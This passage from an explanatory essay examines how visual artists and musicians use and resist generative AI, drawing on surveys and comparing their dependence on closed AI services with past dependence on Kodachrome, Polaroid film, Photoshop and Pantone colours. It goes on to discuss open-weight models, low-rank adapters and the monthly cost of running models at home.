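Eighty per cent of respondents believed they were competing with AI. Ninety per cent said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 54% said it had reduced their income. The gap between the last two figures suggests that some respondents saw a threat to their income but had not yet lost money.

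About a third of the artists had clients or bosses who encouraged AI, a third had clients or bosses who discouraged it, and a third reported neither. Encouragement came mostly from employers. One artist's former boss had said that employees who wanted a future in the company "need to embrace Ai". Freelancers' clients more often discouraged AI, because they worried about copyright, quality or reputation. A third of respondents had shorter deadlines than before, while 65% had seen no change.

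Employees like these depend on AI at least partly because their employers require it. An employer who requires AI will often choose the supplier too, so the employee may have no say in whether to use Adobe or OpenAI. A freelancer with loyal clients has more choice, and one illustrator in the survey dropped all of Adobe's tools because they feared the company would train on clients' work.

Some artists who would like to try generative AI may avoid it because the risk to their reputation is too great. A scientific illustrator said art directors would immediately blacklist anyone they caught using AI, and many conventions ban it from the area where artists sell their work.

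### How many artists use AI?

The 88% would be a poor estimate for artists in general. Jiang and colleagues recruited most of their respondents through the first author's social network, and they acknowledge that a survey about AI's effects on work probably attracted people with strong complaints.

Adobe's surveys, which it uses to promote its AI products, give a very different picture. In its 2025 survey of 16,000 creators, 86% used creative generative AI. According to BuzzInContent's *97% of Indian creators say generative AI is strengthening the creator economy*, the respondents posted content at least a few times a month and most were not full-time professionals. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) includes a smaller survey of professionals, who didn't know it was Adobe's.

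Makridis reports in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* that roughly one in four American artists in a workforce panel run by the polling company Gallup used AI frequently, compared with about one in five workers overall. Gallup did not advertise the survey to the artists as being about AI.

| Who answered | Use of AI | Opinion of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 378 verified visual artists (Jiang and colleagues) | 12% ever use image generators at work | 99% dislike it |
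| Employees in artistic occupations (Makridis) | About 25% use AI frequently | Not reported |
| 16,000 people who post content (Adobe, 2025) | 86% use creative generative AI | 76% say it has helped their business or personal brand grow |
| 403 American creative professionals (Adobe, 2026) | Varies by task | 85.6% positive overall; 46.2% likely to call it a threat to their profession |

Gallup's figure is probably the closest to a typical artist's experience, but it covers any kind of AI, including chatbots used to draft emails, and leaves out people who use AI only now and then. Judging by the last row, many professionals find AI both useful and threatening.

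### Lost work and its causes

Surveys of lost work are also uncertain because many people don't reply. In January 2026, PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reported that figure from a survey of members of the Association of Photographers, a British professional body. About 600 of some 3,000 members replied, according to Schonauer's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI, Says Survey* (2026), so the 58% represents about 350 people. The true share of members who had lost work could be anywhere from about 12%, if none of the others had, to about 92%, if all of them had.

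A photographer who has lost a client can't always tell whether the client switched to AI, cut its budget or found someone cheaper. A survey by Queen Mary University of London found that freelancers and others without standard jobs faced the highest risks from generative AI, but their work was already insecure before it arrived.

Makridis found that from 2017 to 2024, earnings in artistic occupations whose tasks overlap heavily with what language models can do, such as composing, followed a similar course to earnings in less exposed ones, such as dance. Employment grew more slowly in some exposed occupations in 2023, though the differences were modest. These results are evidence against a general collapse. But the data end a year before Jiang and colleagues' survey, and an occupation's average earnings can stay level while some people in it lose most of their income.

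Adobe reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026. This is weak evidence of growing demand, because the company had to change its source of postings in between. More usefully, it found that 85% of the April postings didn't explicitly ask for AI skills.

Artists' behaviour offers better evidence that AI itself is having an effect. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a Japanese website where illustrators share pictures. Illustrators who drew characters from series that AI pictures had flooded cut their uploads more than others did. They also avoided tags that were common on AI pictures and began drawing characters from a wider range of series. They were therefore changing what they drew in response to AI, whether or not they used it. However, an illustrator who uploads less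 may be selling as much as before.

### Reasons for refusal, and its costs

For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 15 queer artists in the United States in spring 2024 about AI. Eight never used it, six rarely did and one sometimes did. The recruitment notice invited people with positive or negative attitudes, but mostly critics replied. Only one of the 15 lived mainly from art, so most were not avoiding AI to protect their main income.

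Many objected to companies training models on art without consent. One fan fiction writer felt guilty for asking ChatGPT to explain a technical concept, because it seemed like a betrayal of other writers and artists. Others valued art as a connection between people. They gave crochet or pottery to friends, and thought a generated picture left out the person giving it. Several worried that managers would use AI to cut jobs or shorten deadlines, and some blamed the economic system more than the technology.

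Closed ownership explains only some of the artists' objections. Training a model with artists' permission would resolve the first objection, and a few participants said such a model would feel more ethical. But a manager can use any model to cut jobs, and a present made with an open-weight model is no more personal than one made with ChatGPT.

Rejecting AI also has drawbacks. One artist no longer puts any work online and shares it only in person. This protects it from AI companies, but most of the people who might enjoy it won't see it. Others described artists recording themselves as they draw so that they can answer accusations of using AI. Some participants made exceptions for tasks outside the art itself, including a science-fiction writer who never uses AI for her stories but has used it to edit pitch letters.

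### Speed, access and new forms

Artists who use AI mention saving time more often than anything else. In eight of Sanchez and colleagues' 29 interviews, artists found chatbots useful for practical jobs such as writing code. Getting a program to run used to take weeks. One artist recalled spending 95% of their time on technical problems, with little left for the meaning of the work, and said easier technology had changed this.

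In Adobe's 2026 survey, 84.8% of American professionals felt positive about using AI to brainstorm. Among photographers, 57.6% made substantial use of it to remove distracting objects from backgrounds, but only 8.1% did so to set up cameras and lights. Photographers seem to be handing over chores and keeping the parts of the job they care about, which would benefit them even if their pictures were no better.

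It is less clear who benefits from the time saved. For the Chinese painter who makes 15 times as many drawings, nearly all of the gain went to an employer. A film director told Adobe that commercial pitches now have to be ready in two or three days. A self-employed artist who charges a fixed fee per job can keep the extra hours, at least until clients learn how quickly the work goes.

AI also lets people make things they couldn't make before. Net Influencer reports that 81% of the creators in Adobe's 2025 survey said this was true of their own content. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which disabled artists used generative AI to work in new media and to help with writing. Adobe also surveyed people training for creative careers. More than half had no formal creative education, and 77% considered AI very or extremely important to their future work. AI has removed a barrier for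 these people, though established illustrators may see them as competition.

Some artists value AI for pictures that nobody would make otherwise. One of the early machine-learning artists uses newer models to extend pictures into large, coherent frescoes and collages, and another is exploring real-time generation for musical performance. Several of the queer artists who disliked AI products admired the strange pictures that early models made. One enjoyed watching "a machine struggling to comprehend stuff" and was sorry that newer systems imitated people's work instead.

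### Does artistic skill still help?

In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) tested whether artists' training makes a difference to the results they get from a generator. They compared 50 professional visual artists, active for 22 years on average, with 49 other people of similar education and language background.

Everyone used the same image model, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo. In four rounds, they tried to reproduce a picture as closely as possible. In another four, they tried to make an image as different as possible from a picture, using a prompt whose opening words were fixed. They had two minutes and 30 words for each prompt. The model then returned four images, and they chose the best. The researchers scored the results by the similarity between pictures, on a scale where 1 means identical.

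The artists did slightly better at both tasks. Their copies were 0.03 closer to the original and their departures 0.02 further from it. Being an artist explained about 3% of the variation in the first task and 1% in the second. The two groups were equally good at choosing among the four images, which were usually so alike that the choice hardly mattered.

The researchers also gave the tasks to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. It matched the artists at copying and beat them by an average of 0.05 at making something different, though the best individual results came from people. In the creative task, the artists' pictures varied more as a group than the other participants' or GPT-4o's.

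The experiment measures skill narrowly. Professionals normally spend more than two minutes on a picture, paint over the result and know what the client wants. Distance from a reference picture is also a crude measure of creativity, since a dull picture can be very different from the reference. The experiment shows that artists' skill helps them write prompts, but not how much it is worth in a whole project.

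People's reported experience with AI made no reliable difference to their scores. The artists probably benefited from their ability to look closely at a picture and describe it, which is the part of prompting skill that carries over when an artist switches services. A longer task might have favoured people who knew this particular model.

### Do artists lose skill by using AI?

Artists who can work by hand can fall back on those skills when a company closes a tool. The director whose Sora clip showed the wrong coat, for example, might paint in the right one. If using AI erodes these skills, artists could find it harder each year to leave, as the news publishers feared they would.

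No study appears to have measured working artists' unaided skill before and after they took up AI. The work on this question is mostly argument. *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026) treats a decline in designers' sketching as a risk, because they can type a request and get a finished-looking picture without working the idea out on paper. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), which discusses freelancers in general, argues that as AI lowers the price of their existing skills, they learn whatever will bring in work this month and have no time to develop deeper ones, which lowers their value further. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper measures a loss of skill.

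Experiments with other kinds of work give mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading questions, about half of them with AI help at first. After the help was removed, those who had used it answered 76% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 89% for the others. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm when people answered follow-up questions without AI, and less educated participants did slightly better if they had used AI earlier. The students in *When ChatGPT is gone* lost their advantage when they lost the chatbot, which is different from becoming worse than they were before. All these tests took place within weeks at most, and several within minutes, so they can't show the effects of years of use.

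The closest evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found these growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. This would be a serious loss if AI caused it, but other things may have changed at the clinics over the same period.

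How people use AI probably affects how well they retain what they learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some of them with AI. Those with AI did better on an unaided test and kept part of that gain a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

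Some artists are guarding against a loss of skill. One creative director told Adobe that they now draw more because AI pictures are so abundant. The Chinese painter who sketches by hand and leaves the colouring to AI also practises drawing regularly, though after a few years they may find it harder to colour a picture without AI.

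## Is this different from dependence on paint, film and Photoshop?

Artists who work by hand still buy their materials from companies, which also withdraw products. Watercolour painters lost a popular pigment, quinacridone gold, when its maker stopped producing it in the early 2000s because car manufacturers no longer wanted it. Painters had no say in the decision, yet few people would think they had lost their independence. Critics of closed AI need to explain why a songwriter who loses a song generator is worse off than a painter who loses a pigment.

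People who think the worry is exaggerated often cite photography, which is a precedent for replacing artists' skills but not for making artists dependent on one company. *Advances in Art*, a 2026 paper on earlier disruptions in art, notes that the daguerreotype of 1839 could do in minutes what painters had trained for years to do. The paper describes the same pattern in today's crisis, although it treats AI's ability to imitate originality and personal expression as new. But the French government bought the rights to the daguerreotype and published the process in 1839, so French photographers didn't need Daguerre's permission to use it.

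Kodachrome, Polaroid film, Photoshop and Pantone colours are better comparisons, because in each case a company controlled something artists used every day. It matters whether the tool still worked after the company withdrew it, whether anyone else could remake it, and how much it shaped the artist's work.

### Kodachrome

Kodachrome, a colour film that Kodak sold from 1935 and that was used mostly for slides, was partly a service, much like a closed generator. Most colour films contain the dye-forming chemicals, but a laboratory had to add them to Kodachrome during development. This was too complex for amateurs, according to the George Eastman Museum's *Images from final roll of Kodachrome donated today to George Eastman House* (2012). Kodak at first included developing in the price, so photographers posted their film to the company and got slides back. A 1954 antitrust case ended this arrangement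 in the United States.

Kodak announced on 22 June 2009 that it would stop making Kodachrome. MPR News' *Kodak retiring Kodachrome film* (2009) reported that the film by then made up a fraction of 1% of the company's still-film sales, and that only Dwayne's Photo in Kansas still developed it. Dwayne's accepted rolls until 30 December 2010 and shut down the last machine in January. Photographers had 18 months to use up their film, compared with 33 days' notice for Sora's app. Once Dwayne's stopped, an unused roll was almost worthless, because laboratories could develop it only in black and white. Kodak considered reviving Kodachrome in 2017, but rebuilding the equipment to make and develop it proved impractical.

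Kodachrome influenced how pictures looked. Steve McCurry, who shot the last roll, praised its "poetic look" and true colours. It also needed plenty of light, which favoured some subjects over others. Colour photography could also have worse biases built in. For decades, laboratories set the colour balance of prints using reference photographs of white women, so darker skin often lost detail.

The default styles of image generators have a precedent in film. But a photographer could learn how Kodachrome would render a red coat and rely on that for years, and film didn't add objects that weren't in the scene, as image generators can.

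### Polaroid

Polaroid stopped making instant film in June 2008 and closed its factories in Mexico and the Netherlands, according to Make's *The Impossible Project* (2009). The Dutch factory, in Enschede, had made more than 1.5 billion packs since 1975, and its last 160 employees lost their jobs (The National, *Back in a flash*). Existing cameras still worked but were useless without film.

A group of enthusiasts, investors and former employees founded the Impossible Project, bought the factory's machinery and leased the building for ten years. EMULSIVE's *Squaring the circle* explains that they did not get Polaroid's intellectual property, so they had to redesign the film from scratch. They also had to change the process because the original chemicals were no longer available. Black-and-white film went on sale in March 2010, 21 months after production stopped.

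André Bosman, who led the project, told NPR that the new Polaroid film was clearer and crisper than the original. Michigan Public's *Click! Polaroid Snaps Back On The Scene* (2010) also quotes the photo historian Claude Cookman, who thought part of the old film's appeal was that its pictures weren't crisp. One early colour version of the new film turned blue over time. A photographer who had stopped halfway through a series could resume it with the new film, but the new pictures wouldn't match the old ones. An album begun with Suno's old model and finished with v6 would have a similar problem.

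The revival was possible because the company had left behind machines, a building and people who knew how to use them. The group could not bring back some other Polaroid formats because the equipment no longer existed. An old AI model would be much easier to preserve, since copying a file of weights costs almost nothing compared with running a film factory. But enthusiasts can't revive a closed model, even if they remember how it worked, unless the company gives or sells them the weights.

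### Photoshop and Pantone

In May 2013 Adobe announced that it would stop developing Creative Suite, which customers bought outright, and release new versions of Photoshop and its other main programs only by subscription. Anyone who owned the last version, CS6, could keep using it, but it gradually became less practical because it couldn't handle every feature of newer files and Mac owners could no longer rely on it after Apple's 2019 system update. Other companies could write competing programs, although none opened every Photoshop file perfectly.

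AI companies could learn from how Adobe handled Creative Suite 2. Owners needed Adobe's servers to activate the software when they installed it. When Adobe turned those servers off, it gave owners a version that didn't need activation. To do the same with v5.5, Suno would have to give subscribers the model itself.

Photoshop mostly doesn't restrict what artists depict, but since 2003 it has blocked users from opening many pictures of banknotes, to prevent forgery. This is a nuisance for an artist who makes collages about money, but it is far narrower than a generator's rules on nudity, violence and famous people.

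The artist and filmmaker Hito Steyerl expected AI to make software subscriptions worse. She told Brown (2023), in *Hito Steyerl on Why NFTs and AI Image Generators Are Really Just Onboarding Tools for Tech Conglomerates*, that people would not be able to get any edition of Adobe's programs without paying extra for AI services. She was partly right. Adobe raised the price of its main plan when it reorganized its subscriptions around AI, but customers can still choose a cheaper plan with very little AI.

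Pantone's numbered colours, which let designers and printers agree on a shade, provide an even closer precedent for a sudden change to an AI service. In 2022 Adobe removed most of Pantone's colour libraries from Photoshop, Illustrator and InDesign after a change in licensing. To get them back, designers had to pay Pantone about $15 a month, or $90 a year, for a plug-in. Some people found that areas in Pantone colours had turned black in their old Photoshop files. Pantone said the built-in libraries were out of date and lacked hundreds of newer colours, but that was a poor reason to break old files.

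Designers had ways around the charge. They could keep an older version of Photoshop, copy its colour libraries into the new one, or convert their colours to ordinary values. The British artist Stuart Semple also released Freetone, a free set of 1,280 very similar colours. It restored the colours on screen but was less useful for work that a commercial printer would match to Pantone's guides. By contrast, a musician whose song generator disappears can't keep an old version or copy its settings.

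### The critics' argument

Critics of closed AI seldom set out their whole case in one place, but their main claims fit together as an argument with five premises:

1. The tool runs on the company's computers. Steyerl told Brown that image generators were a way of drawing people into large cloud services and making them dependent on those services.
2. Artists can't inspect it. SIGGRAPH's *AI and Artistic Autonomy* (2025), an online session held by a computer-graphics association, examined how artists' lack of access to training data, weights and computing power limits their ability to understand and change their tools.
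3. It makes aesthetic choices itself. *Art Notions in the Age of (Mis)anthropic AI* (2024) argues that art gets much of its interest from how artists overcome the limits of a medium. Image generators, it says, give that job to "an opaque algorithmic selection" based on choices other people have already made.
4. It may change without the artist's consent. One speaker at the SIGGRAPH session presented *GPT-ME*, a performance in which the artist speaks words that a GPT model supplies through a wearable device. The artist said that each time OpenAI releases a new version, "my voice shifts".
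5. The company may compete with the artist. *Unlimited Editions* (2025) warns that the business models behind AI art systems may make it harder for artists to earn a living, while the systems themselves draw on artists' work without consent or payment.

The critics conclude that artists who rely on closed AI have less independence than those who rely on film or older software.

The Art Newspaper made a similar case in 2024 when it covered Stanford University's AI Index, which had found that closed models were outperforming open ones and that training a leading model cost more than $100 million. The article raised the concern that talented artists would never be able to design and build such a model themselves, or modify a company's model free of the company's limits on content.

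The second report, *Future Art Ecosystems 4*, by a research team at the Serpentine gallery in London, dealt with the choice artists and institutions face between using the big companies' AI, building their own and working with open models. The team didn't oppose all partnerships with large companies, but wanted these partnerships to give the public more than access to advanced AI.

### Which of the premises are new?

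| Claim | Closed AI tools | Film and older software |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on the company's computers | All | Not true of Creative Suite; Kodachrome developing was similar |
| Artists can't inspect it | All | Equally true of Photoshop's code and Kodak's formulas |
| Makes aesthetic choices itself | All generators, but some follow instructions much better than others | Much weaker; film has a fixed look and some software corrects pictures automatically |
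| May change without consent | All can; some let developers keep using a dated version for a while | True of some subscription software, though users can often delay an update |
| The company may compete with the artist | Some | Less common |

Secrecy is the weakest reason for treating AI differently. Photographers used Kodachrome for decades without knowing its exact formula, and few people who use Photoshop could read its code even if Adobe published it. But they could learn what a film or a blur filter did by trying it a few times. A generator is harder to learn this way, because it can respond differently to every prompt. The question of whose pictures a company used to train its model also has no equivalent with paint.

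The claim about aesthetic choices is stronger, but it isn't specific to closed AI, since several open-weight models handled requests for ugly pictures worse than Google's closed Nano Banana did. For an artist who wants to make more of these choices personally, how well a model follows instructions matters as well as who owns it.

The claim about competition combines two different things. Suno's customers can make songs that compete with recordings by other customers, and Adobe's stock library sells AI-generated pictures alongside photographs by Photoshop users. But a company that only sells noise reduction does not compete with photographers. Taylor and colleagues also note that companies in the creative industries have begun using generative AI to replace or reshape artists' jobs. In that case the competitor is a studio or publisher rather than the AI company.

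Artists also lost work to Kodak's customers, since families who could take their own snapshots had less need to pay for portraits. But those families still had to take the pictures themselves, while a customer who would once have hired an illustrator can now ask an AI company for a finished picture. This makes the threat to illustrators' work larger, but it doesn't make them more dependent on the company unless they also use its tools.

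A tool does the most damage when it both runs remotely and changes without the artist's consent. Artists can often refuse a bad update to a program on their own computer. A remote tool that never changed would be fairly safe to rely on while the company stayed open, but when a remote tool changes, the artist can't keep the old version. Design programs that run entirely on a company's website have the same problem, whether or not they contain AI, but paint, film already in the camera and older versions of Photoshop do not.

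### Does wider access make up for dependence?

One reply is that dependence is worth accepting because artists couldn't otherwise make the work. Woodbridge and O'Hare argue that technical skills such as drawing, lighting, mixing and editing have been the bottleneck in professional creative work for a century, and that AI is turning them into a utility. They write that a teenager with a mid-range graphics card can now make work whose surface quality is comparable to what a full studio could produce in 2020. In their view, taste, intent and willingness to take risks are what matter commercially.

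Even some critics accept part of this. In *AI Art Is Soft Propaganda for the Global North*, Donnarumma (2022) calls image generators "playful and accessible entry points into computational art". He says they wouldn't deserve much criticism if they relied on artists' consent and companies marketed them as software plug-ins. He objects mainly to the claim that they are a new form of art. *Art Notions in the Age of (Mis)anthropic AI* also acknowledges that online generators have lowered technical barriers, although it questions the industry's talk of democratizing art.

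The access argument is convincing for people who had no other way to make a film. But it doesn't show that dependence is harmless, because they also have the most to lose if the tool closes. A beginner who learned to make films only with Sora has to find another generator, while a trained director can go back to a camera and a crew.

The argument also supports AI in general rather than closed AI in particular. The teenager in Woodbridge and O'Hare's example has a graphics card, which they would need to run an open-weight model at home but not to use a website. Closed services do widen access further, since they are easier to set up and work on a cheap laptop.

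### Can artists turn the tools to their own ends?

Artists have often found uses for commercial products that the makers didn't intend. In the 1970s Lucas Samaras turned his Polaroid self-portraits into swirling, distorted figures by pressing and scraping them while the dyes were still soft. Roland sold its TB-303 synthesizer as a substitute for a bass player and stopped making it in 1984 after poor sales. Musicians in Chicago bought used TB-303s cheaply and turned the knobs while the machines played, producing the squelching sound that became the basis of acid house.

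In both examples, the artists physically had the product. Samaras could press on the picture, and the musicians could keep using the synthesizer after Roland discontinued it. Some AI art has worked the same way. For *Zizi – Queering the Dataset* (2019), Jake Elwes added 1,000 pictures of drag and gender-fluid faces to a collection of 70,000 used to train a model, as The Art Newspaper describes. Elwes could do this because he had the training pictures and could retrain the model.

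Artists can still use closed AI in unexpected ways, but they have less to work with. They can write strange prompts, combine the results in ways the company didn't expect, or make work about their dependence, as *GPT-ME* does. An artist who trains a model isn't fully independent either. Refik Anadol built a model from rainforest images, sounds and text with computing from Google and research support from Nvidia, and told The Art Newspaper, "you can't do it without the support of a tech pioneer". But Anadol relied on these companies for help building the model, which is different from relying on a finished model that a company can replace.

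Most people who use AI in creative jobs probably don't want to subvert it. In *A medium that thinks*, Manovich is more interested in the ordinary tools that millions of designers, photographers and filmmakers use than in the modified models the art world recognizes. A designer who needs a clean background on a deadline wants the tool to work as advertised, so we can learn little about how dependence affects that designer from artists who misused their tools.

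Toolmakers have sometimes worked closely with artists. Polaroid employed Ansel Adams as a consultant for decades, lent artists equipment and collected some of the pictures they made. OpenAI also gave artists early access to Sora, but in November 2024 some leaked that access in protest, saying the company was using them for unpaid testing and publicity. After Polaroid went bankrupt, its collection was broken up for sale in 2010, which shows that artists can lose control of where their finished work ends up even when they get on well with a supplier.

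### When is a constraint useful?

Another reply is that artists have always worked within limits, and that limits can help them invent. At the SIGGRAPH session, one artist argued that image generators handle familiar subjects and styles better than rare or complex ones. The artist treated this weakness as an opportunity and made two solo exhibitions from it, *Unreliable Memories* and *Memory, Draw*.

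Steyerl's experience also supports this view. Her 2019 work *This is the Future* used an algorithm that predicts the next frame of a video. The algorithm was so hard to use that few other artists did, and she thinks this is partly why museums still show the work despite its outdated technology. DALL-E was much easier to use, and its look became so common that by 2023 Steyerl thought artists could hardly use it.

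The Serpentine team also doubted that artists need the most advanced AI, since they may want to use narrower systems in more experimental ways. The Art Newspaper was less sure, lamenting that nobody will ever know what the directors Ingmar Bergman and Yasujirō Ozu could have done with the budget of *Ben-Hur*. But both made some of the most admired films of the 20th century without that kind of money, so the example supports the Serpentine team's view at least as well.

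A constraint is most useful if it stays the same long enough for an artist to learn it. A poet knows a sonnet will still have 14 lines next week, and a photographer who loaded Kodachrome knew they would need good light. An artist can learn very little from a content filter that blocks a word on Tuesday and accepts it on Friday. Artists can also give up a constraint they chose, which they can't do with a limit a company has set.

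### What are people objecting to?

Some complaints about AI are really about employers, copyright or the economy. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that people use "AI" to mean a mathematical method, a product, a whole industry or an imagined future machine, often switching between these meanings without noticing. They think that attacking all of these at once makes AI look like an independent force, which draws attention away from the people who decide how to build and use it. They say this suits AI companies, whose leaders also like to present their products as extremely powerful.

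Luccioni and LaCroix's examples from the arts involve several different problems. Some video-game artists report that companies force them to use AI to increase their productivity, while freelance costume designers and children's book illustrators report losing work. Writers have lost book deals over suspicions that they used AI, and Luccioni and LaCroix say these suspicions have disproportionately affected Black and other nonwhite authors. Banning an image generator would not stop false accusations, and a better one would not restore an illustrator's income.

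The same distinction applies to the critics' complaints. Glossy pictures result mostly from how developers train a model. An employee who has to use AI against their will has a problem with their employer. The musician who lost Suno's v5.5 has a problem with who controls the model, and only this complaint is directly about closed ownership.

In *Hito Steyerl* (Shimon), the interviewer suggests that AI is less a new era of technology than a continuation of Silicon Valley monopoly capitalism. This fits the history of Adobe's subscriptions fairly well, but it fits less well with the built-in preferences of open-weight models, which remain after an artist has downloaded the weights and stopped paying anyone.

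Luccioni and LaCroix are less convincing when they argue that broad opposition to AI strengthens the companies. They don't test this claim, and they mention that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted data-centre construction amid public opposition, which AI companies did not want. Technology and business are also difficult to separate in a closed model, because keeping it on a server is both a technical decision about how to run it and a commercial decision about who can have a copy.

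Some critics object to the AI industry for reasons that have little to do with artists' independence. In Le Random's *Hito Steyerl on How It Uses Us*, Steyerl was asked whether anxiety about AI repeats artists' earlier suspicion of computers. She pointed to energy use, surveillance, automation and military uses, and said the climate crisis was not part of the situation in the 1960s. A painter who has never used a generator could share all these concerns, and they would remain even if every artist had a copy of the model.

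## Can open models or legal rights give artists back control?

A copy of Suno's v5.5 would have let the musician with half an album keep using the model, though it wouldn't settle every complaint about AI. Artists can already download and keep open-weight models, but with closed models they have only the rights that the law or their contract gives them.

### What an artist can do with a copy

The main benefit of having a copy of the model is that it changes only when the artist changes it. An illustrator who saves the weights, the program that runs them and the settings for each picture can return to a book in five years and draw its characters with the same model. A model with 12 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 24 gigabytes, so several versions fit on an ordinary external disk.

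The illustrator can also add an adapter, which is the usual name for the small correction that low-rank adaptation produces. In a large model, the original table, *W*, might be 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, meaning that *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, the adapter contains only

4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers

or about 0.8% as many as the original. When the model runs, the table receives a list of 4,096 numbers, *x*, and the adapter changes the result from *Wx* to

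*Wx* + *s* × *B*(*Ax*)

*A* condenses the list to 16 numbers, *B* expands it to 4,096 again, and *s* sets the strength of the correction. When *s* is 0, the artist gets the original model, and when it is 1, they get the full trained style. They can also add two adapters at once, such as one for ink lines and one for a character's face. A rank of 16 keeps the adapter small, but it also limits the correction to 16 independent directions. That is often enough for a palette or a way of drawing, but not for teaching the model a large new subject.

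### One painter's work, decade by decade

Hans Furer has finished almost one painting a month for about 50 years. He and the computer scientist Bernhard Egger fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of these paintings (Egger and Furer, 2026, *AI-Experiment*). They trained versions 1.5 and 2.1 separately on each of five decades of his work, which gave them ten models. They then generated 100 pictures with each model and picked one picture for each decade, which Furer copied by hand in acrylic on canvas.

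The newer version gave more detail for the 1980s, when Furer painted many faces and bodies, but it covered the more abstract pictures of the 1990s with texture that he wouldn't have used. If a service had offered only its latest model, he couldn't have used the older one, which was better for the 1990s.

Fine-tuning also left the models unable to follow prompts, though they picked up Furer's style. Egger and Furer had trained them on pictures without captions, for up to 10,000 steps instead of the usual 800, and turned off a safeguard that helps a model keep its general abilities. The pair welcomed the result because no prompt steered the pictures, but an illustrator who needs a particular subject, such as a fox, would find such a model useless.

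Training the models on Furer's own work did not protect his style from their influence either. The models filled in backgrounds that he usually kept calm. He liked the effect and began painting wild backgrounds himself. This was his own choice, and he had decades of earlier paintings to compare the results with. Furer was the only painter in the project and also co-wrote the paper. He and his co-author judged the pictures by eye.

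### Bending a model in ComfyUI

ComfyUI is a free, open-source program that shows an image generator as connected boxes, one for each stage of the work. For *Explainability-in-Action* (2025), Abuzuraiq and Pasquier built a plug-in that lets artists interfere with those stages. They call this bending, after musicians' practice of rewiring toys and synthesizers to get sounds the makers never planned.

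In the image models they used, one component turns the prompt into numbers. Another, the UNet, removes noise over a series of steps, and a third turns the result into a picture. The UNet has many layers. With the plug-in, an artist opens a diagram of the model, clicks on a layer and chooses an operation, such as rotating its output, multiplying it or adding noise. The program applies that operation at every step, without new training. The artist can also display what a layer has produced, to get some idea of which features it responds to.

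In one demonstration, Abuzuraiq and Pasquier prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with "analog style portrait of a person" and rotated the output of selected layers. They kept the prompt, the seed and the 20 steps the same, so any difference from the normal portrait came from the rotation. Bending restores some of what the early machine-learning artists missed in commercial generators, and it works on a large model that one person could not have trained.

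Abuzuraiq and Pasquier also argue that artists who bend a model for long enough will develop a feel for it, as a potter does for clay. Their study had no participants, so this claim is untested. Researchers could test this by giving artists the plug-in for several months and asking them to predict what each bend will do before they try it.

The same paper warns that websites such as CivitAI, which offer thousands of models and adapters, may encourage people to sample one after another instead of learning any of them well. Artists can keep an open model for ten years, but they benefit little from this if they download a new one every week.

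### Cost and quality

Running a model at home isn't always cheaper than subscribing. Suppose a suitable graphics card costs $800 and lasts four years, and the computer uses 400 watts for 40 hours a month, with electricity at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. Setup takes the illustrator 20 hours, valued at $40 an hour as before. The table compares these assumed costs with the subscription prices given earlier.

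| Way of working | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Midjourney, $10 plan | $10 |
| Suno Pro or Premier | $10 or $30 |
| Adobe Creative Cloud Pro, after the first-year discount | $69.99, including the editing programs |
| Own computer, if it already has a good enough card | About $3 |
| Own computer with a new card | About $20 |
| The same, counting the set-up time | About $37 |

Someone who only wants a few pictures a week is probably better off paying for Midjourney. Running open models on a home computer makes more sense for someone who would otherwise have two or three subscriptions, since one graphics card can run models for pictures, music and some video.

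Video needs more computing power, so how much an artist produces matters more. Woodbridge and O'Hare put the price of Seedance, a video model from TikTok's parent company, at less than $0.14 a second by March 2026. At that price, a three-minute film with ten attempts at every second would cost about $250. That is affordable for a director who makes one film a year, but a studio that makes one every week would spend about $13,000 a year, enough to consider buying its own machines.

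Woodbridge and O'Hare also describe which tools professionals preferred in May 2026, based on practitioners' opinions rather than a blind test. For images, they call the open-weight Flux a favourite for fine control and Midjourney the leader in aesthetics. They would choose Google's Veo 3.1 for finished video and Runway for trying out ideas, and both are closed. Chinese video models, some open-weight, matched or beat American ones on particular points such as movement and character consistency.

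For music, they list ACE-Step, an open model that generates a full song in under ten seconds on a graphics card with less than four gigabytes of memory. Hardware is therefore not much of an obstacle for a songwriter. However, they don't compare its songs with Suno's. The quality gap between open and proprietary models seems smallest for images, where an artist can also fix a weak result by hand.

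### Open models still come from companies

A company that publishes one model can withhold a better or later one. In August 2024 Black Forest Labs released the first Flux in three versions. Anyone could use the fastest for any purpose, the licence for a better one restricted commercial use, and the best was available only through an API. Alibaba published the weights of its Wan 2.2 video model but at first offered version 2.5 only as a service. Companies can't delete copies that people already have, but an old model gradually falls behind newer ones, and fewer people make new adapters for it.

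What an artist owes under a licence can also change as their business grows. Stability AI's community licence, for example, allows free commercial use only while annual revenue stays below $1 million, which covers nearly every individual illustrator but not a successful animation studio.

Artists who use open models can still depend on companies through the tools around those models. Woodbridge and O'Hare report that investors valued the company behind ComfyUI at $500 million by May 2026, and that the program now includes boxes that call closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If an artist's workflow includes one of these boxes, that part will stop working when the company that owns the model retires it. Egger and Furer also combined open and commercial tools, fine-tuning an open-weight model on computers rented from Google and animating the paintings with both commercial and open-weight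 video models.

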